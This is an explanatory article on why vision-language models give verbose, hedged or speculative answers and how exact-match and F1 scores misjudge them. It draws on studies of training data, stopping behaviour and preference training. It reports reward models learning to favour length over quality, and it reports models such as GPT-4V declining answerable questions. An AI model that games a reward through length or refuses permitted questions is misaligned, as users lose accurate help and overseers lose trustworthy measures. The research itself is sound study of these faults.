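# Verbose and hedged answers from vision-language models, and why exact match and F1 misjudge them

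## What are verbosity, hedging and parsimony in an answer about an image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People show the model a photograph and ask what plant is in it, what a jar contains, or whether a mark on a leaf is a sign of disease. Researchers call this task visual question answering and distinguish two forms of it. The expected answer is a word or two in the short form, while in the long form it is several sentences or paragraphs and may include reasons and advice.

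Long-form answers from these models often include more than the asker wanted, such as side remarks, cautions and lists of possible causes. Two stages of training shape how the models reply. Instruction tuning trains a model further on pairs of requests and good responses, and preference training pushes it towards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. The resulting answers take time to read, and they distort the usual automatic scores, which compare a model's words with those of a human-written reference answer.

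### Three replies about tree bark

For *MIRAGE*, Dongre, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a test set from questions and photographs that the public had sent to Ask Extension, a US service where university-affiliated experts and trained volunteers give advice about plants. One person had found four defects in the bark of a tree in a soggy back yard and asked whether they were a problem. A sapsucker, a small woodpecker that drinks sap, also seemed to have been around.

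The expert replied in just under 100 words. The scars looked old and well healed, and there was no rot. The expert could not tell what had caused them and suggested a lost branch or winter cracking. Either way, the scars did not look worrisome. The sapsucker's shallow holes were no problem either, since trees tolerate hundreds of them. The expert recommended no treatment.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote about 300 words under four headings. It attributed the patches "almost certainly" to a sapsucker, then explained how the birds drill, how trees seal off wounds, how much damage a broadleaf tree can bear, and when damage around the trunk can kill one. It then suggested checking for new holes each spring, wrapping the trunk in mesh or hanging up shiny tape, improving the drainage, and laying mulch. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote about 230 words. It gave four possible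 causes (old injury, infection, sapsuckers, waterlogging) and a five-point checklist that ended with a possible call to a tree specialist. Newer models have since replaced both, so the replies are more useful for clarifying concepts than for ranking models.

Dongre and colleagues call the expert's reply brief and decisive, and they use the example to illustrate how models drift into tangential or overly cautious elaboration. The expert was decisive about whether the tree needed help, which was what the owner had asked, but openly unsure about what had caused the scars. GPT-4.1 was confident about the cause.

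### Length, tangents, hedges and speculation

"Verbose" is a loose word for replies like these, because it covers four features that can each occur without the others.

A long answer need not contain anything superfluous. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives "How do I make this boxed cake?" as an example of a question that needs a long answer. Every step of the recipe is relevant to the question, and none of it is guesswork.

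A tangent is content that may be true but does not bear on the question. It can be a single sentence, like the one in the bark expert's own reply explaining that sapsuckers eat sap and the insects stuck in it. A mistake can also lead to a tangent. When another gardener asked about insects on a rose of Sharon, GPT-4.1 misidentified them as harlequin bugs, then recommended crop rotation for any cabbages growing nearby.

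A hedge is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" or a list of alternatives. An answer can be fully hedged and still short, such as "Hard to tell."

Speculation is a claim made without adequate evidence, whether or not it is hedged. GPT-4.1 expressed near certainty about a cause that the expert could not establish from the same photograph. It also stated, citing unnamed research, that trees can tolerate sapsucker damage to 25–30% of the trunk's area. Qwen2-VL hedged its speculation. It named a fungus and a bacterium that might be involved if the bark was splitting or oozing, signs that the owner had not reported.

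Separating these faults matters in practice because fixing one can make another worse. Cutting GPT-4.1's reply to its first sentence would remove nearly all the tangents but keep the unsupported diagnosis. Deleting "may" and "might" from Qwen2-VL's reply would turn tentative guesses into false assertions.

Verbosity in the strict sense is length beyond what the asker's need calls for, so measuring it requires some idea of the need. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supply one for text-only questions. For each question they write a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If the minimal answer has B characters and the model's reply has L, the excess is

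max(0, L − B).

Borisov and colleagues score brevity separately from correctness, so a wrong answer can get a perfect brevity score. The method suits questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They revise or drop any question if people keep disagreeing about its minimal answer, and many questions about photographs would probably cause such disagreement. For example, tree owners asking about a photograph of their tree would differ on whether "no treatment needed" is enough or the answer should also explain why.

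### Informativeness and parsimony

Informativeness is how far an answer narrows down what the asker needs to know. Information theory offers a simple way to express it. If the asker begins with n equally likely possibilities and a true answer leaves k of them, the answer has supplied

log₂(n / k) bits.

Suppose the tree's owner is deciding whether to treat the tree or leave it alone. The expert's reply rules out one of the two options, so it supplies log₂(2/1) = 1 bit, which is all the question calls for. Qwen2-VL's 230-word answer leaves both options open, so it supplies log₂(2/2) = 0 bits. The result changes if the owner wants to know the cause instead. If eight causes are equally plausible beforehand, Qwen2-VL's list of four supplies 1 bit if the true cause is on it. GPT-4.1's single cause would supply 3 bits if it were right, and would mislead the owner if it were wrong. How informative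 an answer is therefore depends on what the asker needs to know and whether the answer is true, and a word count doesn't measure either.

Short answers can be uninformative too. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims? (2025)*, a test of small language models, includes pairs of good and bad replies to everyday questions. The good reply to "What did you eat for supper?" is "Tomato soup", and the bad reply is "A dish". Other bad replies are too wordy instead, adding words that give no information, such as that a neighbour lives in a house.

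Parsimony means giving the simplest account that fits the evidence, in no more words than the asker needs. Dongre and colleagues use the term "diagnostic parsimony" and connect it with Occam's razor, the principle of making no more assumptions than necessary. They also cite psychological work by Michael Pacer and Tania Lombrozo, who found that people have a strong bias towards simpler explanations.

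The definition calls for both few hypotheses and few words, but the bark replies show that an answer can have one without the other. GPT-4.1 offered a single hypothesis, a bird, in 300 words, while the expert was brief but left two or more causes open. A single cause is parsimonious only if it fits what the photograph shows. An expert who sees healed scars and no rot has reason to rule out treatment, but no reason to choose between a lost branch and a cold winter as the cause.

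### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, set out much the same demands half a century ago. He treated conversation as a cooperative effort in which each party contributes what the shared purpose requires at that stage. From this he drew a set of maxims in four categories:

- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
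- Quality: try to say what is true, and do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice illustrated quantity with a mechanic repairing a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. For manner, he imagined a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" matching the score of a song, instead of writing that the singer "sang" it. Both versions describe the same event, but readers of the longer one will conclude that the performance was dreadful.

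Tangents break the maxim of relation, unsupported speculation breaks the maxim of quality, and padding breaks both the maxim of manner and the upper limit on quantity. Grice was unsure that the upper limit needed its own maxim, since surplus information might only waste time and the maxim of relation might already exclude it. But he also saw that surplus information could mislead, because hearers assume the speaker had some point in adding it. Even if every sentence in the answer were true, the tree's owner might well read that damage around more than half the trunk can kill a tree and wrongly infer that GPT-4.1 had found signs of this in the photograph.

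The maxims are poorly suited to measuring answers. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding (2022)*, a survey of how computers handle meaning in context, reports that researchers who tried to program the maxims directly found them vague and overlapping. Later linguists recast them as a trade-off between the speaker's effort and the listener's. Laurence Horn's version has two opposed rules, to say as much as you can and to say no more than you must. This trade-off may help explain why models and experts differ. A volunteer answering dozens of gardeners has to spend time on every extra paragraph, whereas a model can add one without such effort, and the reader bears most of the burden.

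Extra words in a question can also make a model's answers worse. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added modifiers that made questions about images flout Grice's maxims. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did worse on the altered questions.

### Honest hedges and evasive ones

When Grice's maxims conflict, a cooperative speaker gives an honest hedge. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the questioner needs, but naming a town would mean making a claim without evidence. The questioner learns the region and also that the speaker does not know the town.

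A hedge of this kind still carries information. If the tree's owner thinks the scars are as likely to be harmful as harmless, and a reliable expert says they are 90% likely to be harmless, the owner's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The hedged answer therefore gives the owner roughly half as much information as a certain answer would.

Another exchange in *MIRAGE* shows a useful hedge. The owner of a 25-year-old dogwood with peeling bark asked whether the tree could be saved. The expert wrote that it was a little difficult to tell from the photographs but that it looked like twig and branch canker, a fungal disease, then advised pruning the infected branches and invited the owner to write back if the description did not fit. The expert thus explained the source of the doubt, gave a best guess and left the owner a way to correct it. Huh and colleagues found the same pattern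 in answers from human describers and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. One example is a guess that a jar might hold pasta sauce, judging by its colour, with a warning that the label was not fully legible.

An evasive hedge uses the same vocabulary to avoid commitment. Qwen2-VL's opening, that several factors could have caused the defects, would suit almost any photograph of damaged bark. One test of a hedge is whether its wording would have changed with different evidence. Another is whether the asker can still act on the answer. The bark expert's uncertainty about the cause passes, because the verdict holds whichever cause is true. A single reply is rarely enough to tell whether a model's hedge is evasive, so one has to check over many questions whether the model is wrong more often when it hedges.

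### How long an expert's answer is

Experts can also write longer answers than the bark reply. Huh and colleagues compared answers to 600 questions that blind and low vision people had asked about their own photographs. The existing short-form answers, from crowd workers, averaged 1.7 words. The researchers encouraged twenty experienced image describers to write in detail, and their answers averaged 41 words. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, while those of five other models of the time averaged only 12 to 27.

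The researchers also sorted sentences by function, mostly with an automatic classifier. Among answers to answerable questions, 53% of the describers' and 58% of GPT-4V's contained auxiliary information, such as the colour of the trousers when the question was about the T-shirt. Explanations appeared in 35% of the describers' answers and 69% of GPT-4V's, and suggestions in 6% of the describers' and 35% of GPT-4V's. On this evidence, GPT-4V added extra description about as often as people did, but it explained and advised more often.

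Reference answers are not always written entirely by experts either. Those in the standard test set of *MIRAGE* average 163 words, much longer than the bark reply. About half of the experts' original replies contained web links, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 work the linked material into the text. They also removed replies in which the expert expressed uncertainty about the answer or referred the asker elsewhere. The reference answers are therefore wordier than the experts' original replies, and probably less hedged. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, receives the question, the expert's answer and the model's answer. It writes out its reasoning before it gives scores, including one for parsimony.

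### The visible answer and the reasoning before it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. Borisov and colleagues measure only the text the user sees and treat over-reasoning as a separate failure. They cite work by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, who gave models problems whose answers were already in the question. Models with preference training still produced long calculations and often introduced errors.

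Some studies of length count the reasoning and the answer together, which can make a model that gives short answers seem more verbose than one that gives long answers. Suppose one model spends thousands of tokens reasoning about a photograph of bark and then replies, "These are old scars; no treatment needed." Another reasons briefly and gives the tree's owner a page of possibilities. The first model would be expensive to run and have the higher total, but its answer would be quicker to read.

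## Why does training make these models answer at length?

### How large the excess is

Borisov and colleagues used their minimal sufficient answers to build a test, YapBench, and tested 76 models on it. Its 304 prompts are all in English. Sixty give the model little or nothing to answer, such as a row of dots, the number 42 or the word "help". For these, the minimal reply is a short request for clarification or an "OK." Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and the other 118 ask for one line of computer code. The researchers sent each prompt without background instructions, so the replies reflect each model's default behavior.

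A model's score is the average of three medians, one for each kind of prompt, in characters beyond the minimal answer. GPT-5 overshot by a median of 272.5 characters on the near-empty prompts, 8.5 on the factual questions and 21 on the code, so its score is

(272.5 + 8.5 + 21) / 3 ≈ 100.7.

| Model | Near-empty prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
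| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 | 168 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 | 1427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the wordiest, with a score 63 times as high. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Among the 57 with a known release date, the correlation was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Borisov and colleagues infer that verbosity depends on the later stages of training rather than on a model's size or ability. The wide spread among models of similar age supports this inference, though these are finished products that differ in many ways at once. The results run to December 2025, and the leading labs have since replaced their flagship models.

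A hundred characters is about one sentence, so the better models add little on these questions. GPT-4.1 wrote a median of perhaps fifteen extra words on factual questions, but its reply about the tree bark was about 200 words longer than the expert's. Questions with one-word answers probably underestimate how much a model adds when it answers an open question about a photograph.

Many of the 76 models accept images, but YapBench tested them only on text. The scores do not suggest that adding vision by itself makes a model wordier. In reasoning mode, Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 602.8 and a text model of the same size scored 260.3. The order was reversed for Z.ai's models, with GLM-4.6V, which accepts images, scoring 410.5 and the text model GLM-4.6 scoring 930.7.

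Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. When the researchers asked for the smallest planet, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then incorrectly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

When Borisov and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 only the digit 1, it replied with a paragraph about the number. Its reasoning included the option of asking for clarification, then continued, "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information". They had sent no such instruction, so the model most likely learned this idea of helpfulness in training, which hints at why these models answer at length.

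### Instruction data

In 2023 the length of an open vision-language model's answers depended heavily on who or what had written its instruction data. GPT-4 wrote the data for LLaVA, an early and influential model. GPT-4 turned captions and object positions from COCO, a standard image collection, into conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises, without access to the photographs. LLaVA learned to converse well about images but did badly on academic tests that expect a single word. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, because its training data had too few such questions.

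InstructBLIP, another model from that year, had the opposite fault of answering too briefly. When it was asked about a picture, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", it replied "yes". Its developers had mixed LLaVA's data with academic question sets whose answers are very short.

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for InstructBLIP's failure. First, its training questions came in a bare "Q: … A: …" format that did not indicate whether the answer should be short or long, so the model had no cue for when to be brief and became brief in general. Second, the developers left the language model unchanged during this stage and trained only a small module that feeds it visual information. That module had to control answer length, which was probably beyond its capacity.

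Liu and colleagues addressed this by adding one sentence to training questions with short answers: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Other examples lack the sentence, so the model can learn to be brief on request and to write at length otherwise. In one demonstration, the model answered a question about the colour of a man's shirt with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt," but with the extra sentence it answered "Yellow." It gave both answers before any visual instruction tuning, so its language model could already follow such a request, and the tuning had to preserve that ability.

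The effect shows up on MME, a yes/no test of visual perception. The original LLaVA scored 809.6. Adding VQAv2, a large set of short-answer questions about images, raised the score to 1197.0, and adding the format sentence raised it to 1323.8. Liu and colleagues credit the whole rise to VQAv2 in their text, but their table shows that 387 points came with the data and 127 with the sentence. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation, the score fell slightly, from 27.7 to 26.3, when the format sentence was added. The sentence seems to have helped the model give answers in the expected form rather than see better. The final model, LLaVA-1.5, also used more data and a higher-resolution image encoder.

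If instruction data sets the style of a model's answers, a small amount of it might be enough to change that style. *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by first training a model on 1.66 million examples from 187 academic tasks, most with answers of a few words or a sentence or two. The model was then trained further on 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples, equal to 0.06% of the first set.

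The second stage raised the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, which rates free-form answers, from 38.5 to 78.3. Scores on tests of knowledge and perception barely moved or fell. MME went from 1537.8 to 1490.6, and MMMU, a set of college-level questions, went from 34.4 to 34.3. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model learned a format people prefer from the GPT-4 examples but gained little capability. The score on MM-Vet rose from 33.4 to 38.0, which fits this conclusion less well, but MM-Vet also uses free-form answers, so style may have helped there too. An LLM judge scores LLaVA-Bench, and such judges tend to favor longer answers, so the jump to 78.3 may overstate how much more useful the answers became.

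LLaVA-Bench scores fell when Xu and colleagues used more than 1,000 of these examples, and the model increasingly answered "yes" when asked about objects that were not in the picture. When they mixed the 1,000 examples into the academic data instead of saving them for the end, the model scored only 52.7 on LLaVA-Bench. Even with 158,000 GPT-4 examples in the mixture, it scored 63.9. The data used last in training may therefore affect a model's style far out of proportion to their share of the total.

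Newer work suggests that wordy instruction data can also make a model worse at being brief when asked. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on text-only tasks before and after visual instruction tuning. In one task, the model had to classify a film review using only the word "positive" or "negative". Other versions replaced these labels with "foo" and "bar", or swapped them so that a good review had to be labelled "negative". A model can only succeed on those versions by following the instruction, because its usual associations with the words are useless or misleading.

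After tuning on LLaVA's data, both models did worse. Given a favourable review, the original Llama 2-Chat answered "positive", as instructed. The tuned version answered, "The sentiment of the movie review is positive," which was correct but not in the requested format.

To find the cause, Shiono and colleagues made two versions of 5,000 new training examples. Both used the same images, but only one included instructions about the form of the answer, such as writing in lower case. Models trained on that version followed the test instructions better. The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced the images with written captions, so the main cause was the lack of format instructions in training rather than the images themselves.

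Adding these 5,000 examples to LLaVA's 150,000 improved format-following in both models. With Llama 3.1, the share of the correct label's words that appeared in the answer hardly changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, but the overall score, which penalises extra words, rose. The model had mostly been giving the right label already, and the new data trained it to leave out the rest of the sentence. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 45.4 to 49.0 for the Llama 3.1 version and fell from 50.4 to 49.4 for the Llama 2 version, so the added data did little harm elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the new examples, and in a sample of 100, only 83% followed their format instructions.

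A related explanation for the decline is that visual instruction data trains a language model to write in a style unlike its own. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, had each language model rewrite the conversational part of LLaVA-1.5's training data in its own style while keeping the meaning. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 then improved on all twelve visual tests. The study, done in 2023, measured style rather than length, so its results suggest that training on an unfamiliar style hurts performance, but not that it makes answers longer.

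### Learning when to stop

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end-of-sequence token that finishes the answer. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that training on overly detailed captions makes vision-language models less likely to produce this token, so they keep writing after they have described everything they can make out.

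To produce a detailed training caption, a language model may rewrite several people's notes and the output of specialised vision programs as one long paragraph. The caption can mention a small background object that the vision-language model's image encoder does not pick up. Suppose the first four sentences of such a caption cover everything the encoder picks up. After the fourth, the vision-language model assigns a high probability to stopping, but the training caption continues with a fifth sentence.

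Ordinary training then penalises the model for wanting to stop. If z_j is the model's raw score for token j, the probability of the correct next token y is

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The training loss is −log p_y. Reducing it raises the score of the correct token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The end-of-sequence token is one of those others. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the first word of the fifth sentence 0.3, and everything else 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20, and most of the downward pressure falls on the end-of-sequence token. Over many captions the model learns to continue at the points where it would have stopped, and it has to fill the extra sentences with guesses.

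This account assumes that the model's tendency to stop depends on what it sees. It might instead depend only on how long the text has become. To tell these apart, Yue and colleagues took LLaVA-1.5-7B and its training captions and changed the input without changing the length of the text:

- Covering the image with noise, so that there was less to describe, made the end-of-sequence token more probable.
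- Placing a second, unrelated image beside the first, so that part of the picture was still undescribed, made it less probable.
- Hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model, so that the description seemed less complete, also made it less probable.

Length alone cannot explain these shifts. Yue and colleagues infer that the model compares its text with the image and becomes more likely to stop as the description becomes more complete. A separate analysis of the model's attention fits this inference. The model drew about equally on the current sentence and all earlier sentences combined when predicting an ordinary word, but mostly on the earlier sentences when predicting the end of its text.

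Their remedy leaves the end-of-sequence token out of the sum whenever the training caption continues:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_{j ≠ end} exp(z_j).

In the example above, the probability of the correct word becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and the loss falls to about 0.29. More importantly, the loss no longer pushes down the score of the end-of-sequence token. Where the caption ends, the ordinary formula applies, so the model still learns to stop there.

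Yue and colleagues gave several existing models one extra round of training with this change and had them describe 500 COCO photographs. They counted the captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph, and measured object recall, the share of objects in the photographs that the captions mentioned.

| Model | Average length | Captions with an absent object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
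| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 66.3% → 66.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 64.8% → 57.1% |

With the new formula, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions that were a quarter shorter and produced a quarter fewer faulty ones, but recall fell by 2.8 points. The same extra training with the ordinary formula left the error rate roughly unchanged, which suggests that the new formula caused the improvement. Cutting captions short or favouring the end-of-sequence token during generation gave a worse balance between errors and recall. The new formula reduced recall much more for the older LLaVA-7B, whose captions were already short. One likely reason is that the formula never penalises a model for stopping too early.

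In a second experiment, Yue and colleagues kept the ordinary formula but changed the training data. They scored each example by how strongly it would discourage or encourage stopping. Removing the 20% that discouraged stopping most shortened the trained model's captions from an average of 57.8 to 45.5. Removing the 20% that discouraged it least lengthened them to 100.6, although the average length of the training examples barely changed (from 178.3 to 176.8). Answer length therefore depends on more than the average length of the training examples. The size of the effect is uncertain because removing a random 20% also lengthened the captions, to 68.9.

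These experiments are direct evidence about vision-language models, but only about 2023 models asked to describe pictures. Yue and colleagues did not test visual question answering, where a model asked whether a tree needs treatment has to judge when it has answered the question, not when it has described the whole photograph.

### Preference training

In preference training, a model writes its own answers and earns rewards for the better ones. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a reward model, which predicts the ratings. It learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. If R_A and R_B are its scores for two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

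exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Many researchers had noticed that this process lengthened answers, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the cause to the reward model. The study used a text-only model, Llama-7B, and three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply (RLCD).

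Raters favoured the longer answer only slightly, choosing it in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. The reward models greatly amplified this preference. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between a model's score and the answer's length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The strengthening happens because the reward model learns length more easily than quality. On most pairs of answers, its predictions stayed close to 50/50 throughout training. It was confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored a longer answer that people had rejected. For WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer one. Balancing the pairs so that long and short answers won equally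 often did not reliably remove the problem. For RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

Training against these reward models made the answers longer. To see what else had improved, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. For WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers. About 27% remained for RLCD and 53% for Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

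They then removed quality from the reward altogether. The new reward was

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With the target of 120 tokens that they used for RLCD, an answer of 60 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 120 tokens earns 1, whatever they say. OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, compared the results with answers from the model before preference training. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

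| Preference data | Average tokens before → after training on the learned reward | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The raters were language models and may have favored long answers, which probably explains part of this result but cannot explain all of it. Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while those from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had therefore changed the answers in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original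 model ruled out repetition, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer. Consistent with this, removing the penalty lowered the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%.

Training can also lengthen answers when there is no separate reward model. Borisov and colleagues cite work that found this effect with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves.

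### Training to reason

Many newer models are also trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Their responses still get longer, even though the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Elongation*, an undated entry in a personal glossary of model behaviour, attributes this to longer chains of reasoning giving the model more chances to reach the right answer.

The training objective can also bias models toward long answers. The original form of GRPO, a widely used training method, averages the penalty for a wrong response over its tokens. If the total penalty is 1, each token of a 100-token wrong response receives 0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token one receives 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones.

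Both effects lengthen the reasoning, but not necessarily the visible answer, the only part YapBench counts. Borisov and colleagues ran some models with reasoning switched on and off. Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changed, from 97 without reasoning to 99.2 with it. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2's excess halved, from 426.2 to 215, while Alibaba's Qwen-Plus's tripled, from 267.3 to 800.3. A model that works out the answer in its hidden reasoning may have less to explain in the visible answer, but evidently not every developer has trained for that.

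### From text to images

The experiments on instruction data and stopping used vision-language models. Singhal and colleagues' experiments on preference training used only text, and so did YapBench. Preference training could still affect answers about images, either because developers apply it to the vision-language model directly or because its effects carry over from the language model inside. Jing and colleagues note that language models acquire their writing style mostly in the later stages of training, and that some end up concise and others verbose.

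Shiono and colleagues' results suggest that inheritance does not fully explain the long answers. Meta had already given Llama 2-Chat preference training, yet it could answer "positive" when told to use one word. It began answering in full sentences only after further tuning on examples that never asked for a particular format, so in that case the instruction data caused the change. Commercial models may differ, because their developers can apply preference training after visual instruction tuning. If the last stage has the most influence on style, as Xu and colleagues' results suggest, a reward model that scores longer answers higher could override any brevity the model had learned from the instruction data.

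## Do models hedge too much, or in the wrong places?

Instruction-tuned models add vague and cautionary text, and more of it when they are unsure, but they seldom mark the doubtful claim as doubtful. The evidence therefore supports only part of the common complaint that these models are over-cautious, attaching a warning to every answer and listing possibilities when the user wanted a single answer.

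### Longer answers when the model is unsure

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) use the term "verbosity compensation" for responses that could carry the same meaning in fewer tokens, even though the prompt asked for a concise answer. They compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure what to say.

They tested 14 models on five sets of text-only questions. Four sets required the model to find a fact in long documents, such as research papers, books or film scripts. The fifth came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Every reference answer had at most three words, and the prompt told the model to use a single phrase if possible, so the researchers could count any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

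Every model gave verbose answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 13.6% of its answers. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, and the 50.4% in the study's abstract is GPT-4o's result on only the questions about books and scripts. For the worst model, Mistral 7B, the study's text gives an average of 74.2%, but the model's five results average about 54%.

The researchers then read verbose answers that were not fully correct and found five patterns. One was needless formatting, such as quotation marks. The table shows an example of each of the other four.

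| Pattern | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player was quickest over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |

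The first and third answers avoid commitment without using a word like "possibly", so a search for hedging words would miss them.

Verbose answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Verbose answers averaged 12 points lower than concise ones. The gap was widest for Llama 3 70B on the research papers, where recall was 28.2% for verbose answers and 55.8% for concise ones. Recall does not penalise extra words, so if anything it favoured verbose answers. The pattern had exceptions, and stronger models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

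Uncertainty rose with answer length on two measures. For open models, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words. For a closed model, they sampled several answers and measured how much these differed. They suggest that when a model is uncertain, it spreads probability thinly over many possible first words, so no informative word stands out. The model then starts with a safe opening, such as a phrase from the question, and needs more words to finish the sentence.

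The study shows that length can be a warning sign of a wrong answer, but not that padding causes the mistake, since a hard question could cause both. When the researchers passed Mistral 7B's verbose answers to GPT-4o, only 16.2% of the final answers were verbose, a smaller share than either model produced alone. Length is probably a weaker warning sign in everyday use, where nobody has asked for a three-word answer and models usually write at length.

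### Padding and refusals in answers about images

Models also pad their answers about images. Huh and colleagues examined answers to blind users' answerable questions and found information from outside the image in 45% of GPT-4V's answers and 12% of the human describers'. For example, a model asked to identify a frozen food might add where the dish comes from and how people cook it.

The evidence that models guess about mood and purpose is more indirect and comes from the instructions developers write to prevent such guesses. *Mage-VL* (2026), which introduces a vision-language model, uses a captioning prompt that bans "serene", "cozy", "atmosphere" and "sense of", along with verbs such as "suggesting" and "hinting". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to write captions, uses a prompt that forbids speculation about "deeper meanings or intents". Developers would be unlikely to write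 such rules if models never did these things, but the rules don't show how often they do. The *ClaimDiff-RL* prompt also requires 200 to 300 words, which could encourage padding when the picture is simple.

The prompt in *Mage-VL* also bans "appears", "likely", "possibly" and "perhaps", and requires the model to delete such wording or rewrite it as fact. The aim is to keep only what anyone could verify from the image. But rewriting a guess as fact turns "possibly a jar of pasta sauce" into "a jar of pasta sauce". A model trained on captions like these would also see few examples of visual doubt.

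Some models also decline to answer when they could. Huh and colleagues counted answers with a sentence admitting that the describer or model could not answer the question:

| Source of answer | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human describers | 6% | 56% |
| GPT-4V | 38% | 59% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini | 2% | 14% |
| LLaVA | 2% | 14% |

GPT-4V fits the complaint that models are too cautious, while Gemini and LLaVA had the opposite fault and answered nearly everything. GPT-4V's admissions of failure were also a weaker sign that a question was unanswerable than the describers' were. The describers were about nine times as likely to admit failure on an unanswerable question as on an answerable one, while GPT-4V was only about one and a half times as likely. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the table illustrates two kinds of error rather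 than how current models behave.

### Reluctance to volunteer doubt

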